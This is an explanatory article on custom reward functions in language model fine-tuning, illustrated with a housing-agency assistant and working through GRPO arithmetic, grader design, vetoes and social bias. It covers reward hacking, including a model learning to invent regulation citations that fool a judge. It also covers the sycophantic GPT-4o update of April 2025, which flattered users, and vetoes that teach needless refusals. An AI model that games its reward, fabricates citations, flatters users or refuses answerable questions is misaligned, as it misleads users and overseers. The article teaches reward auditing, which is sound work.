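# Custom reward functions in language model fine-tuning: encoded bias, harmful incentives and how to audit them

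## How a custom reward function trains a language model

A custom reward function is a rule that scores a language model's answers with a number. The people who fine-tune the model write the rule, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a score and adjusts its behavior. It suits qualities that are easier to check than to demonstrate, such as whether a program passes its tests or a letter covers every point on a checklist. The rule may also reward features its author never considered, and the model tends to learn those too.

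A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from a very large body of text. All later training is called post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to reproduce good answers to prompts. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about failed training runs, divides post-training into three types: supervised fine-tuning, which teaches form; preference tuning, which teaches taste as measured by a learned judge; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which teaches judgement as measured by a program such as a unit test. A custom reward function can combine a judge and a program in one score, so the last two types are often combined in practice.

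### The training loop

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for customers who write their own rewards, describes a cycle of sampling, grading and updating:

1. The policy model, which is the model in training, writes several answers to one prompt. Each answer is a rollout.
2. The reward function scores every rollout.
3. An optimiser changes the model's weights slightly, so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

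The cycle then repeats with the changed model. Nobody has to supply a correct answer. However, OpenAI warns that a model with a 0% success rate on a task cannot improve this way, because no sample scores better than the others.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes a typical training sequence. The company first fine-tuned a model on 776,000 worked mathematics examples, then ran reinforcement learning on about 144,000 questions, sampling 64 answers to each. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7% during the second stage.

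### Who writes the reward

Laboratories write reward functions for their own models. For example, DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero with rule-based rewards for accuracy and format, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*.

Cloud companies have passed the same task to their customers. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* describes a service in which the customer supplies scoring code or chooses an AI model as judge, and Amazon runs the training. The service supports one of Amazon's own models and two open-weight models, one from OpenAI and one from Qwen. OpenAI is winding down its own service, which is already closed to new users.

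Users of open-source trainers have the most freedom in designing a reward. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual for a widely used trainer, requires only a function that takes prompts and answers and returns one number per answer. The manual's first example uses a single line of logic to reward length, giving 2.0 to an answer of two tokens and 4.0 to an answer of four. Training with it would make a model wordier, whether or not the extra words helped a reader.

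Instead of a hand-written rule of this kind, developers can use a reward model, which is a second neural network. To build one, they collect pairs of answers, ask people which is better, and train the network to give the preferred answer a higher score. The network's criteria are encoded in its weights, so nobody can simply read them. Developers can inspect a hand-written rule line by line, but it covers only what its author thought to check.

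*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the weaknesses of reward models and of programs that check answers. A reward model compresses varied human judgements into one number and picks up easy cues such as an authoritative tone. A program that checks only the final answer does not assess how the model reached it. Many custom rewards fall between the two because developers hand part of the scoring to an LLM judge (a language model prompted to score answers), and the judge's blind spots become part of the reward.

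### From scores to advantages

A hypothetical public housing agency wants an assistant that answers tenants' questions about rent, repairs, deposits and notices to quit. It starts from a freely available chat model, gathers questions from its own correspondence, and writes a reward function that scores each answer between 0 and 1. The agency wants answers that state the rules correctly, tell the tenant what to do next, and treat every tenant alike.

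One tenant writes that the heating has been off for three weeks. The policy model produces four answers. The best one explains the landlord's duty to repair, gives the deadline, names the form to send, and scores 0.9. Two others explain the duty but omit the deadline, and each scores 0.6. The last advises patience and scores 0.3.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* and that Amazon's service also uses, converts each score into an advantage:

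advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. Here the mean is 0.6, so the scores differ from it by +0.3, 0, 0 and −0.3. The average of the squared differences is 0.045, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.212. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives advantages of about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The optimiser applies an answer's advantage to every token in it. It therefore makes the first answer more likely and the fourth less likely, and leaves the probabilities of the middle two roughly unchanged, although both answers are mostly correct.

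An older algorithm, PPO, estimates the expected score with an extra network about as large as the policy model. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory. Comparing answers within a group also cancels any bias that lowers all their scores equally. Suppose the agency's grader took 0.1 off every answer to tenants with Turkish surnames. Both the four scores for such a tenant and their mean would fall by 0.1, so the advantages would not change. A bias affects the advantages only if it changes how answers to the same question compare, for instance if the grader marks down detailed answers only when the tenant has a Turkish surname.

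### When a small bonus is the only difference

If all four answers are equally good and score 0.6, every distance from the mean is zero and the group provides no training signal. But suppose the grader adds 0.01 to one of them because it opens with "Dear Sir or Madam".

The mean becomes 0.6025, with the favoured answer 0.0075 above it and the others 0.0025 below. The standard deviation is about 0.00433, so the favoured answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. The answer with the salutation therefore gets a larger advantage than the best answer about the heating did. With a bonus of 0.1, the distances and the standard deviation are all ten times larger, so the advantage is still 1.73. For any bonus b, the calculation is 3b/4 divided by √3·b/4, and b cancels to leave √3. In a group of G answers the figure is √(G − 1), or 2.65 for a group of eight, Hugging Face's default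 size.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) describes the same cancellation for groups of two, where normalisation keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove a related result for rewards that are either 1 or 0. If k of G answers succeed, the update equals a direction (away from the failures, towards the successes) multiplied by √(k(G − k))/G. This multiplier is 0.433 for one success in four and 0.5 for an even split. A group whose answers differ only in the salutation produces the same advantages as a group with one success in four, so its multiplier is 87% of the one for an even split between right and wrong answers.

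How much this matters depends on how often groups tie. Bay and Yearick used solve rates from Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems, to estimate that 44% of groups of eight answers would tie, with all eight right or all eight wrong. For a question that a model answers correctly 95% of the time, their formula gives about 66%. Both figures assume a checker that marks answers only right or wrong. If the developer adds a second grader with a slight irrelevant preference, that preference determines which answers are rewarded in the tied groups. Giving the second grader a low weight doesn't prevent this, because Hugging Face's trainer by default adds up the weighted scores before normalising them.

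### Limits of the result

The figure of 1.73 comes from arithmetic on an idealised group, and several features of real training change it.

Trainers add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero or nearly zero. In NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo*, the default is one millionth. A bonus of 0.01 still produces an advantage of 1.73, and the advantage shrinks noticeably, to roughly 0.52, only when the bonus is about a millionth. The constant therefore does little against bias. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the advantage estimate also depends on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing the summed squares by G − 1 instead of G lowers 1.41 to 1.22 and 1.73 to 1.5.

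Real differences in quality dilute a bonus much more effectively. If one of the two middling answers about the heating gets the extra 0.01, its advantage is about 0.035. Random variation has a similar effect within one group, where a bonus of 0.01 is hard to detect if an LLM judge's scores vary by several hundredths. But this variation favours different answers in different groups, while the bonus always favours the same feature. Over thousands of groups, a net push towards that feature remains, far weaker than an advantage of 1.73 but steady. Normalisation also makes updates less reliable when a prompt's scores are nearly equal. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's updates that rises as the spread of rewards falls.

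Some variants of GRPO do not divide by the group's standard deviation. Dr. GRPO, for example, only subtracts the mean. verl, another open-source trainer, has a setting that turns off the division. Hugging Face's trainer has one too, and can instead divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch of prompts. The table shows the salutation's advantage in a group of four under each rule, assuming a batch standard deviation of 0.2.

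| Rule | Bonus of 0.01 | Bonus of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the group's standard deviation | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Divide by the batch's standard deviation | 0.0375 | 0.375 |
| No division | 0.0075 | 0.075 |

Without the division, the best heating answer has an advantage of 0.3, forty times that of a salutation worth 0.01. That ratio is much better, but Nathan Lambert explains in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that dropping the division also gives less weight to questions the model almost always gets wrong, where a rare correct answer may be the most useful lesson. DAPO, a third variant, discards groups whose scores are identical. This does not help with the salutation, because a bonus of any size makes the scores differ.

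### The KL penalty

GRPO as DeepSeek published it has a second part, a penalty that keeps the policy model near its starting point. The penalty compares the policy model with a reference model, usually a copy saved after supervised fine-tuning. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when both models give every token the same probability and grows as they diverge. Training then maximises

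expected reward − β × KL divergence

where β sets how tightly the penalty holds. DeepSeek used 0.04. For a single token, GRPO estimates the divergence as q − ln q − 1, where q is the reference model's probability for that token divided by the policy model's. If training has doubled a token's probability, q is 0.5 and the estimate is about 0.19. Multiplied by 0.04, that comes to less than 0.01.

The penalty is needed because a reward function is most reliable on the kind of answers its author had in mind. Wang and colleagues describe how strong optimisation moves a model towards unusual answers, where the score no longer matches real quality. The penalty slows that drift, but it applies to every departure from the reference model, good or bad. A new salutation changes only a few tokens, so it adds very little to the penalty.

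Many training runs now omit the KL penalty. Hugging Face sets β to zero by default, calls this common practice, and cites several studies in which GRPO worked without the penalty. Those studies trained models on reasoning problems with checkable answers, so a housing agency that relies on an LLM judge has weaker grounds for omitting it. The agency would also have no log of the KL divergence, which the trainer records only when β is above zero.

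### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

The score that training increases is a proxy reward, a measurable substitute for the quality the reward function's author wants. Wang and colleagues define the "proxy gap" as the true objective minus the proxy reward, for a given prompt and answer. Reward hacking means earning a high proxy reward without doing what the author wanted. OpenAI uses the term this way when it warns customers that a model may learn to score well "without actually being correct". Some theorists use a stricter definition, which Wang and colleagues also report, in which optimising the proxy must worsen expected performance on the true objective. A harmless salutation that earns points would count as reward hacking only under the first definition. Verma describes a run that would be concerning under either definition, in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

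It helps to split the score into parts:

score = intended quality + bias + noise

If the agency scored one answer a thousand times, the bias would be the average score minus the quality the agency meant to measure, and the noise would be each score's distance from that average. Bias in this statistical sense means any systematic error, including social prejudice. Fixed code returns the same score every time, so all of its error is bias. An LLM judge usually has both bias and noise. The agency can measure noise by repeating the scoring, but to detect bias it needs evidence from outside the grader, such as a housing lawyer's opinion of the same answers.

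Three different failures can follow, and the agency would have to look for each of them separately.

The reward may encode a prejudice. Suppose the judge gives higher marks to answers that ask for proof of legal residence, but only when the tenant's name looks foreign. Answers to the same question then get different scores, so subtracting the group mean doesn't remove the preference, and the assistant learns to ask for proof from tenants with foreign-looking names.

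The reward may encourage harmful answers. Suppose the agency is short of staff and adds points when a tenant does not write again. An answer that talks a tenant out of a valid repair claim then scores well. The grader measures exactly what the agency asked for, so comparing its scores with the instructions reveals no bias. The fault is in the instructions themselves, and someone can find it only by checking what happens to the tenant.

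The reward may also reinforce deceiving the grader. Suppose the judge gives marks for citing the relevant regulation but cannot look regulations up. An invented paragraph number scores as high as a real one, and higher than an admission that the assistant does not know which rule applies. Wang and colleagues make the same point with a valid proof and a fabricated one that receive identical scores. If three answers in a group admit uncertainty and one invents a citation, the answer with the invented citation gets the positive advantage, and the next round of training makes such answers more common.

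## Writing the reward: graders, weights and vetoes

To build its reward function, the housing agency has to choose graders that each score one aspect of an answer, and a formula that combines the scores. OpenAI's *Graders*, a manual for customers of its fine-tuning service, describes four basic graders: a string check, a text-similarity score, the customer's own Python code, and a model prompted to score the answer. A "multigrader" combines their scores arithmetically. Laboratories also use reward models and feedback from users.

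In a post about its Foundry fine-tuning service, Microsoft (2026) advises customers to use the simplest grader that works and to prefer deterministic ones, such as string checks and code. These are faster and cheaper than a prompted model and give reproducible scores. However, because their scores don't vary between runs, any error is bias rather than random noise.

### String match and text similarity

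A string check compares an answer, or one field of it, with a reference text and returns 1 or 0. It suits questions with one short correct answer, such as whether a repair is the landlord's duty or the tenant's. It usually errs by rejecting a correct answer in an unexpected form. OpenAI's examples are 1 instead of 1.0 and an abbreviated state name. A looser check passes any answer that contains the reference text, so it can accept wrong answers. If the agency sets it to look for "14 days", it passes an answer that lists 7, 14 and 28 days, or one that wrongly tells the tenant to ignore the 14 days.

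Short answers also make it easier to get reward by guessing. With two labels, random guessing scores 0.5 on average. If nine in ten training questions have the answer "landlord", a model that always writes "landlord" averages 0.9. OpenAI suggests splitting the labels into finer ones or asking open questions, and its grader manual recommends balancing the data or giving rare cases more weight.

Text similarity measures how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer. One such measure, ROUGE-1, counts shared single words. Suppose the reference is "The landlord must repair the heating within 14 days". An answer that changes 14 to 40 shares eight of nine words and scores 0.89. The answer "Your heating has to work again in two weeks" is correct, but it shares only the word "heating" and scores 0.11. The agency should therefore use text similarity only where the wording itself matters,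 for instance to tolerate a small misspelling in a name. OpenAI's manual also lists a comparison of embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as numbers, but customers can use it only for evaluation, not training.

### Python code

Code can check anything the agency can express as a procedure, such as whether the answer names a form from the official list, gives the deadline stored with the question, and stays under a length limit. It can also catch some invented citations by comparing each paragraph number with a list of real ones. But it cannot verify that a real paragraph supports the claim, so a model could learn to cite the same real paragraph for every claim.

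The service's limits affect what the code can check. OpenAI limits the code to 256 kB and two minutes of running time and blocks network access, so the list of regulations must be included with the code or the training data. AWS allows up to 15 minutes and calls to outside services, according to *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models*.

When a customer's grading code crashes, OpenAI's service records a score of 0. If the agency's date parser crashes on "within a fortnight", a correct answer containing that phrase scores the same as a wrong one, and the model learns to avoid the phrase. A misspelt field name can also distort scores. Microsoft warns that if a grader refers to a missing data field, the job may fail silently or score answers incorrectly. The agency should therefore count errors separately from genuine zeros, as OpenAI's training log does for each grader.

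### LLM judges and rubrics

An LLM judge suits open-ended answers, where comparing strings or running a procedure can't measure quality. OpenAI's example is a judge for a model that answers questions about a fictional company's security policy. The judge's prompt contains a rubric with five levels from 0 to 1 and the full policy, so the judge can compare each answer with the policy.

That rubric contradicts itself. It assigns 0 to answers that "hallucinate", or invent, policy details. Yet it gives 0.5 to a sample answer claiming that the company encrypts data in transit, which the policy never mentions. A judge that follows the sample will give partial credit to invented details that should score 0 under the written rule.

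Narrow questions leave less room for such conflicts. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) report in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that language models are more accurate when they decide one specific point, such as whether a text contains an apology, than when they rate an answer against a long policy. Larger graders were also more accurate. The researchers labelled 518 answers by hand and tested four sizes of grader model on yes/no statements about them. From the smallest model to the largest, mean accuracy was 44%, 68%, 75% and 94%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The 94% may be optimistic, because the researchers had tuned the grader's prompts on the same answers.

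Microsoft recommends starting with its cheapest judge, GPT-4.1-nano, and moving to larger ones once the rubric is stable. That saves money on early experiments, but results from a weak judge may be a poor guide to how the rubric will work with a strong one. The agency would have to retest the rubric after each change of judge. It would also have to test for preferences that aren't in the rubric, including social bias.

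### Reward models and user feedback

A reward model predicts which answers people would prefer. It is worth using when people can recognise a quality but cannot define it well, and when the developer can pay for many comparisons. Its errors often come from the people who supply those comparisons. In one experiment by Mu and colleagues, some annotators ranking answers about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which does not help someone in another country. A reward model trained on such rankings can learn the same preference, and correcting it often requires new labels.

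User feedback, such as a thumbs-up button, measures whether an answer pleased the reader. It is plentiful and comes from real questions. However, a tenant who asks about an eviction notice usually cannot tell whether the deadline in the answer is correct, and may prefer a reassuring answer to an accurate one. The agency would do better to use complaints to find answers that a housing lawyer should inspect, and to keep ratings out of the reward until it has compared them with the lawyer's opinion.

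### Testing a grader against experts

Before training, the agency can check whether a grader puts answers in the right order. OpenAI advises customers to collect answers of differing quality, have experts grade them, and confirm that the grader's scores rank them the same way.

One set of three answers is weak evidence, because a random grader would put them in the right order a sixth of the time. More sets solve that problem, but if the experts' best answer is always the longest, a rule that rewards length still passes every test. The agency therefore needs sets that include short good answers, long bad ones, polite wrong ones and blunt correct ones. OpenAI also recommends running the judge on several candidate answers to see whether its scores are stable, and adding difficult cases as they turn up.

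Passing this test before training does not guarantee that the grader will work during training, because the policy model will start producing answers that the test did not include. OpenAI describes a symptom of this problem, in which the model gets high scores from the grader but low scores from experts. Experts therefore have to grade new answers as training proceeds.

### Which services still run custom graders

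OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service, which has been closed to new customers since May 2026. On June 3 it also announced the end of its evaluation platform, along with the graders that customers used there. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini, the only model available for its reinforcement fine-tuning, and for customers' fine-tuned versions of it. Under OpenAI's latest timetable, remaining customers will be unable to create any fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027.

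Amazon and other companies still sell the same kind of service. Microsoft offers text, model and code graders for o4-mini, and for GPT-5 by invitation. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes customer-written rewards for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and its *Quickstart* explains how to connect a scorer that the customer hosts. Fireworks AI, a smaller provider, supports pattern checks and graders that run generated code against tests, and advises customers to start with pattern checks. An agency that keeps its scoring code, judge prompts and expert rankings in its own files can take them to another provider, but would have to train the model again.

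### When a weighted sum pays for harm

Most custom rewards use several graders, usually combined in a weighted sum. Suppose the agency gives helpfulness a weight of 0.5, tone 0.3 and safety 0.2. A tenant whose heating has failed asks how to warm a bedroom with a charcoal grill, which can fill the room with carbon monoxide. One answer cheerfully gives full instructions. Another warns of the danger and refers the tenant to the emergency repair line.

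| Answer | Helpfulness | Tone | Safety | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the grill | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Warning and referral | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.59 |

The harmful answer scores 0.21 higher than a referral, although every grader worked as intended. The helpfulness grader measured whether the answer did what the tenant asked, and the harmful answer did. In a group of one such answer and three referrals, the harmful answer gets an advantage of 1.73.

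To find how much weight safety would need for the referral to get the higher reward, let that weight be s and let helpfulness and tone share the rest in their present ratio of 5 to 3. The harmful answer then gets a reward of 1 − s. The referral's scores for helpfulness and tone have a weighted average of (5 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.8) ÷ 8 = 0.4875, so its reward is 0.4875(1 − s) + s. This is higher than the harmful answer's reward when s is above 0.5125 ÷ 1.5125, or about 0.34.

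That threshold holds only for this pair of answers. A curt refusal that scores 0 for helpfulness and tone needs a safety weight above 0.5 to beat the harmful answer. Partial safety scores make the problem worse. At a weight of exactly 0.5, an answer that gives the instructions with a brief warning, and scores 1 for helpfulness, 1 for tone and 0.5 for safety, beats the referral by 0.75 to 0.74.

The same problem can arise from terms that seem to have nothing to do with safety. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) presents SAFE-PRO, a training method for models that handle both images and text. Its developers first tried a reward from earlier work that included a bonus for efficiency, and found that the bonus discouraged the model from asking clarifying questions in risky situations. They replaced it with

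reward = safety + helpfulness − over-refusal + efficiency

where each term has its own weight. The safety weight is large enough to dominate, and the efficiency weight is small. The over-refusal term applies when the model refuses a harmless request, and the developers mixed harmless requests into the training data to measure it. For safety to dominate in this way, its weight has to exceed everything an unsafe answer could earn from the other terms.

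### Vetoes and what they cost

A veto sets the whole reward to zero when a check fails, so no amount of helpfulness can make up for the failure. OpenAI's multigrader can express one by multiplication:

(0.5 × helpfulness + 0.3 × tone + 0.2 × safety) × floor(safety + 0.5)

The last factor rounds the safety score to 0 or 1. The charcoal instructions now get a reward of 0, and the referral's reward stays at 0.59. In the group with three referrals, the harmful answer's advantage changes from +1.73 to −1.73. The designer still has to choose the cut-off. With this one, instructions with a brief warning and a safety score of 0.5 pass the veto and get a reward of 0.90.

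A stricter cut-off would stop that answer, but it would also make false alarms more likely, and these are the main drawback of a veto. Suppose a tenant asks how to restore the pressure in a boiler. The best answer follows the manufacturer's manual and should score 1 on everything. But if the safety check wrongly fails a fraction p of answers that mention a gas appliance, the full answer's average reward is 1 − p. A vague referral that scores 0.59 gets a higher reward once p exceeds 0.41, and the model learns to refuse questions it could safely answer.

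A check that misfires on 2% of all answers may misfire on most answers about boilers, so the agency has to measure the false-alarm rate for each topic. A veto also removes information when every answer in a group fails. If four dangerous answers all score zero, the model can't learn which was the least dangerous.

Published advice on grader design favours graded scores. OpenAI recommends a smooth score over pass/fail because the optimiser can then respond to small improvements. Microsoft recommends partial credit across outcome, tool use and safety to protect against reward hacking. That advice is sound for ordinary quality, but partial credit in a weighted sum also let the charcoal answer win. The agency could reasonably veto a short list of severe failures that it can detect reliably, and use weights for everything else. If a check is unreliable, a human should review the answers it flags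 before the agency sets their rewards to zero.

### Rule-Based Rewards and what followed

OpenAI had worked on the same problem in 2024 with Rule-Based Rewards. Mu and colleagues broke a safety policy into yes/no statements about an answer, which they called propositions: it contains an apology, it refuses, it is judgmental, it provides what the user asked for. A language model estimated the probability that each proposition was true. The total reward was

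reward model score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

where each φ is one of these probabilities, or a combination of several, and each w is its weight. The reward model had learned from comparisons of helpfulness only.

The researchers generated sets of answers with a known ranking and fitted the weights so that the total reward reproduced it, rather than choosing the weights by hand. For a request the model should refuse, a set might contain a good refusal, two refusals with faults such as a judgmental tone, and an answer with the forbidden content. The agency could fit its own weights the same way, using many ranked sets instead of the single pair in the calculation above. The fitted weights would still be reliable only for the kinds of answers in those sets.

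The method scored 97.1 on an F1 measure that combines safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for training with human safety feedback and 95.8 for training for helpfulness alone. The model trained with rules was about as safe as the one trained with human feedback and made far fewer needless refusals. Its F1 score was 5.4 points higher than the human-feedback model's, but only 1.3 points higher than the helpfulness-only model's.

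OpenAI's next method, deliberative alignment, taught its o1 and o3 models to reason about the written policy before answering, but the reward still depended on whether the model correctly complied or refused. That made the models' responses sensitive to wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests for the same information about setting off a pyrotechnic compound. o3 answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the blunter one.

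Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, bases the reward more on the answer than on the user's apparent intent. The reward is helpfulness × safety, with both scores between 0 and 1. A severe violation gets a safety score of 0, which makes the reward 0, as a veto would. A minor violation lowers the safety score, and the reward falls in proportion to that score.

Multiplication alone would not put the referral ahead in the charcoal case. Instructions with a brief warning, rated 1 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, would earn 0.5, and the referral only 0.3. OpenAI's definition of helpfulness also includes indirect help, such as a clear reason for refusing and a useful alternative. A referral rated 0.8 for helpfulness under that definition would outscore the instructions. The agency could broaden its own helpfulness rubric in the same way, whatever formula it uses.

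Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers to each. They trained two models that differed only in the type of safety training. The safe-completion model was safer on requests that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes, and about as safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. A comparison of o3 with GPT-5 gave similar results but is weaker evidence, because those models also differ in many other ways. OpenAI ran both comparisons itself and used a language model for much of the grading.

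### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

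OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

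Adding users' ratings to a reward can make it favour flattery even if the primary signal is unchanged. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while users rate them 0.5 and 0.9. The candid answer scores 0.1 higher on the primary signal but 0.4 lower on the ratings, so the flattering answer gets the higher combined reward once the ratings make up more than a fifth of the total weight.

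The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those of behavior. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new model and compares the results. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time, but none of its pre-release evaluations measured it. The company weighed the testers' unease against the positive results and chose to launch, a decision it later said was wrong.

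The A/B test was a poor check on this change. One of the measures OpenAI uses in such tests is the thumbs-up and thumbs-down rate, which was also the new reward signal. A model that had learned to please raters would probably do well on that measure. To test a new reward signal, a developer needs evidence from another source, such as experts who read the answers without knowing how users rated them.

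By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, to reduce the harm quickly, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

In its first statement, OpenAI blamed the failure on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term user satisfaction more weight. In a fuller account published on May 2, it also promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before release. It would also announce small updates and list their known limitations.

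These explanations come only from OpenAI, which called its diagnosis an early assessment. It gave no measurements of the separate effects of the ratings, the memory changes and the fresher data, so the case does not show how much of the change came from the thumbs-up signal. It is still good evidence that a combined reward can produce sycophancy that standard tests miss.

### The reward specification

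OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy before the update, but the company had no release test for it. A reward specification should therefore link each intended behavior to a grader or a test, and list any behavior that has neither.

The first part describes the intended behavior in enough detail that two people would give the same answer the same score. Mu and colleagues provide a useful model with two policies, one that defines categories of request and one that sets the right type of response to each: a brief refusal, a more sympathetic refusal, or compliance. For the housing agency, a question about resetting a boiler might call for full instructions from the manual, while a question about heating a bedroom with charcoal might call for a warning and the emergency line's number. This part should also record the weights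 and vetoes, and the reasons for them.

Next, the agency should list the known gaps. It might write that its judge cannot look up regulations, that nobody has measured the safety check's false alarms on gas appliances, and that no grader measures whether a tenant's repair gets done. It should also name the exact version of the judge, because a replacement may score the same answers differently. OpenAI says the GPT-4o version in its own example of a judge is due to shut down on January 14, 2027.

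The last part lists answers that must never score well, written out in full so that a program can score them whenever someone changes a grader, a weight or a judge. It should also include some good answers that must not score badly, because otherwise a reward that favours refusing everything could pass the check.

| Test answer | Required result |
|---|---|
| Explains how to heat a bedroom with a charcoal grill | Total reward of 0 |
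| Gives the same instructions with a brief warning | Lower reward than the referral |
| Cites a paragraph that does not exist | Lower reward than admitting uncertainty |
| Tells a tenant with an invalid claim that it will succeed | Lower reward than explaining the problem |
| Explains a boiler reset correctly from the manual | Passes the veto and beats a vague referral |

The agency's original weights fail the first two tests. The second answer earns 0.90 with those weights, even after the agency adds the veto with a cut-off of 0.5. The agency would have to raise the cut-off or rewrite the helpfulness rubric, then rerun the whole list before training.

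## How social bias enters a reward function

The answers on the agency's test list vary in the advice they give, but the tenant is always the same, so the list would not reveal a reward that works against some groups of tenants. Bias can enter unintentionally through the rules the agency writes, the human judgments used to train a reward model, the underlying pretrained model, or earlier safety training. Under GRPO, the bias matters only where it changes the relative scores of answers to the same question.

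### Rules that stand in for quality

A hand-written reward rule can use readability as an easy proxy for quality. The Flesch reading-ease formula subtracts 84.6 points for each syllable in the average word. In a 50-word answer, addressing the tenant as "Papadopoulos" instead of "Smith" adds four syllables and lowers the score by 6.8 points on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 100. Including the name "Smith" makes almost no difference to the score. But when the policy model writes several answers to Ms Papadopoulos, those that leave out her name score higher, and the model learns to drop it.

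A grammar checker designed for standard English would count features of other dialects as errors. Even a length limit could penalise them. In *The Dialect Tax* (2026), the Oxford computer scientist Elle measured about 0.07 more tokens per word in African American English than in standard English with the same meaning. At that rate, a 200-word answer in African American English is about 14 tokens longer, so a penalty per token would discourage an assistant from replying in the dialect.

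The best-documented cases involve toxicity and hate-speech detectors, which a developer might add to a reward as a ready-made safety check. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) cites earlier findings that toxicity detectors often show racial bias, particularly against African American Language. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes hate-speech detectors that wrongly flag words such as "Muslim" and "mosque" because their training data contained these words mostly in hateful text.

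Suppose the agency uses such a detector as a veto, and a tenant reports that a neighbour insults her for being Muslim. An answer that names the problem as religious harassment of Muslims and explains her rights may get a reward of 0, while a vague answer about getting along with neighbours passes. The bias changes how answers to the same question rank, so GRPO doesn't cancel it. These findings cover only the detectors, not how much a model trained against one would change.

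### Whose preferences the data records

Most developers fit a reward model to annotators' choices with the Bradley–Terry model:

probability of preferring A to B = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

Suppose 80% of the agency's annotators are homeowners, who prefer answer A 70% of the time, and 20% are tenants, who prefer it 20% of the time. Together they choose A in 60% of comparisons. The reward model fits this with a score gap of ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.405, in favour of A. The tenants' disagreement makes the gap smaller, but A still ranks first. If the answers in a group differ only in this respect, GRPO's normalisation removes even that reduction.

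*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes a similar theoretical path, in which a systematic shift in raters' judgments changes the gaps between scores and, in turn, the odds of each answer. The paper acknowledges that the size of this effect in real systems has not been measured.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models on 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans to find out whose opinions the models match. Each model scored every answer. Elle converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the responses of 60 demographic groups, on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (perfect match).

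How closely a reward model matched people's opinions depended mainly on the model. On a second dataset, drawn from conversations between people and language models, the match with all respondents together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. But the models tended to match the same groups best. On the survey questions, the average correlation between their rankings of groups was 0.67, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. They most closely matched the opinions of people from the American South with less formal education, and matched those of some religious groups and people with more extreme political views less closely. The models' rankings agreed strongly for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), but weakly for ethnic groups (0.3).

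Elle also tried to correct the mismatch with three kinds of prompt that described the group whose views the reward model should reflect. The prompts had small effects, and most models matched the groups better without them. An agency that finds such a mismatch is therefore unlikely to fix it by describing the group in the prompt.

The study did not compare the reward models' opinions with those of the people who labelled their training data, so it does not show that annotators caused the pattern. Converting scores to percentages may also contribute, because a reward model whose scores lie close together will look like a population split evenly between the answers, and will match any group with widely spread opinions. The data dates mostly from the third quarter of 2024, so newer reward models may differ.

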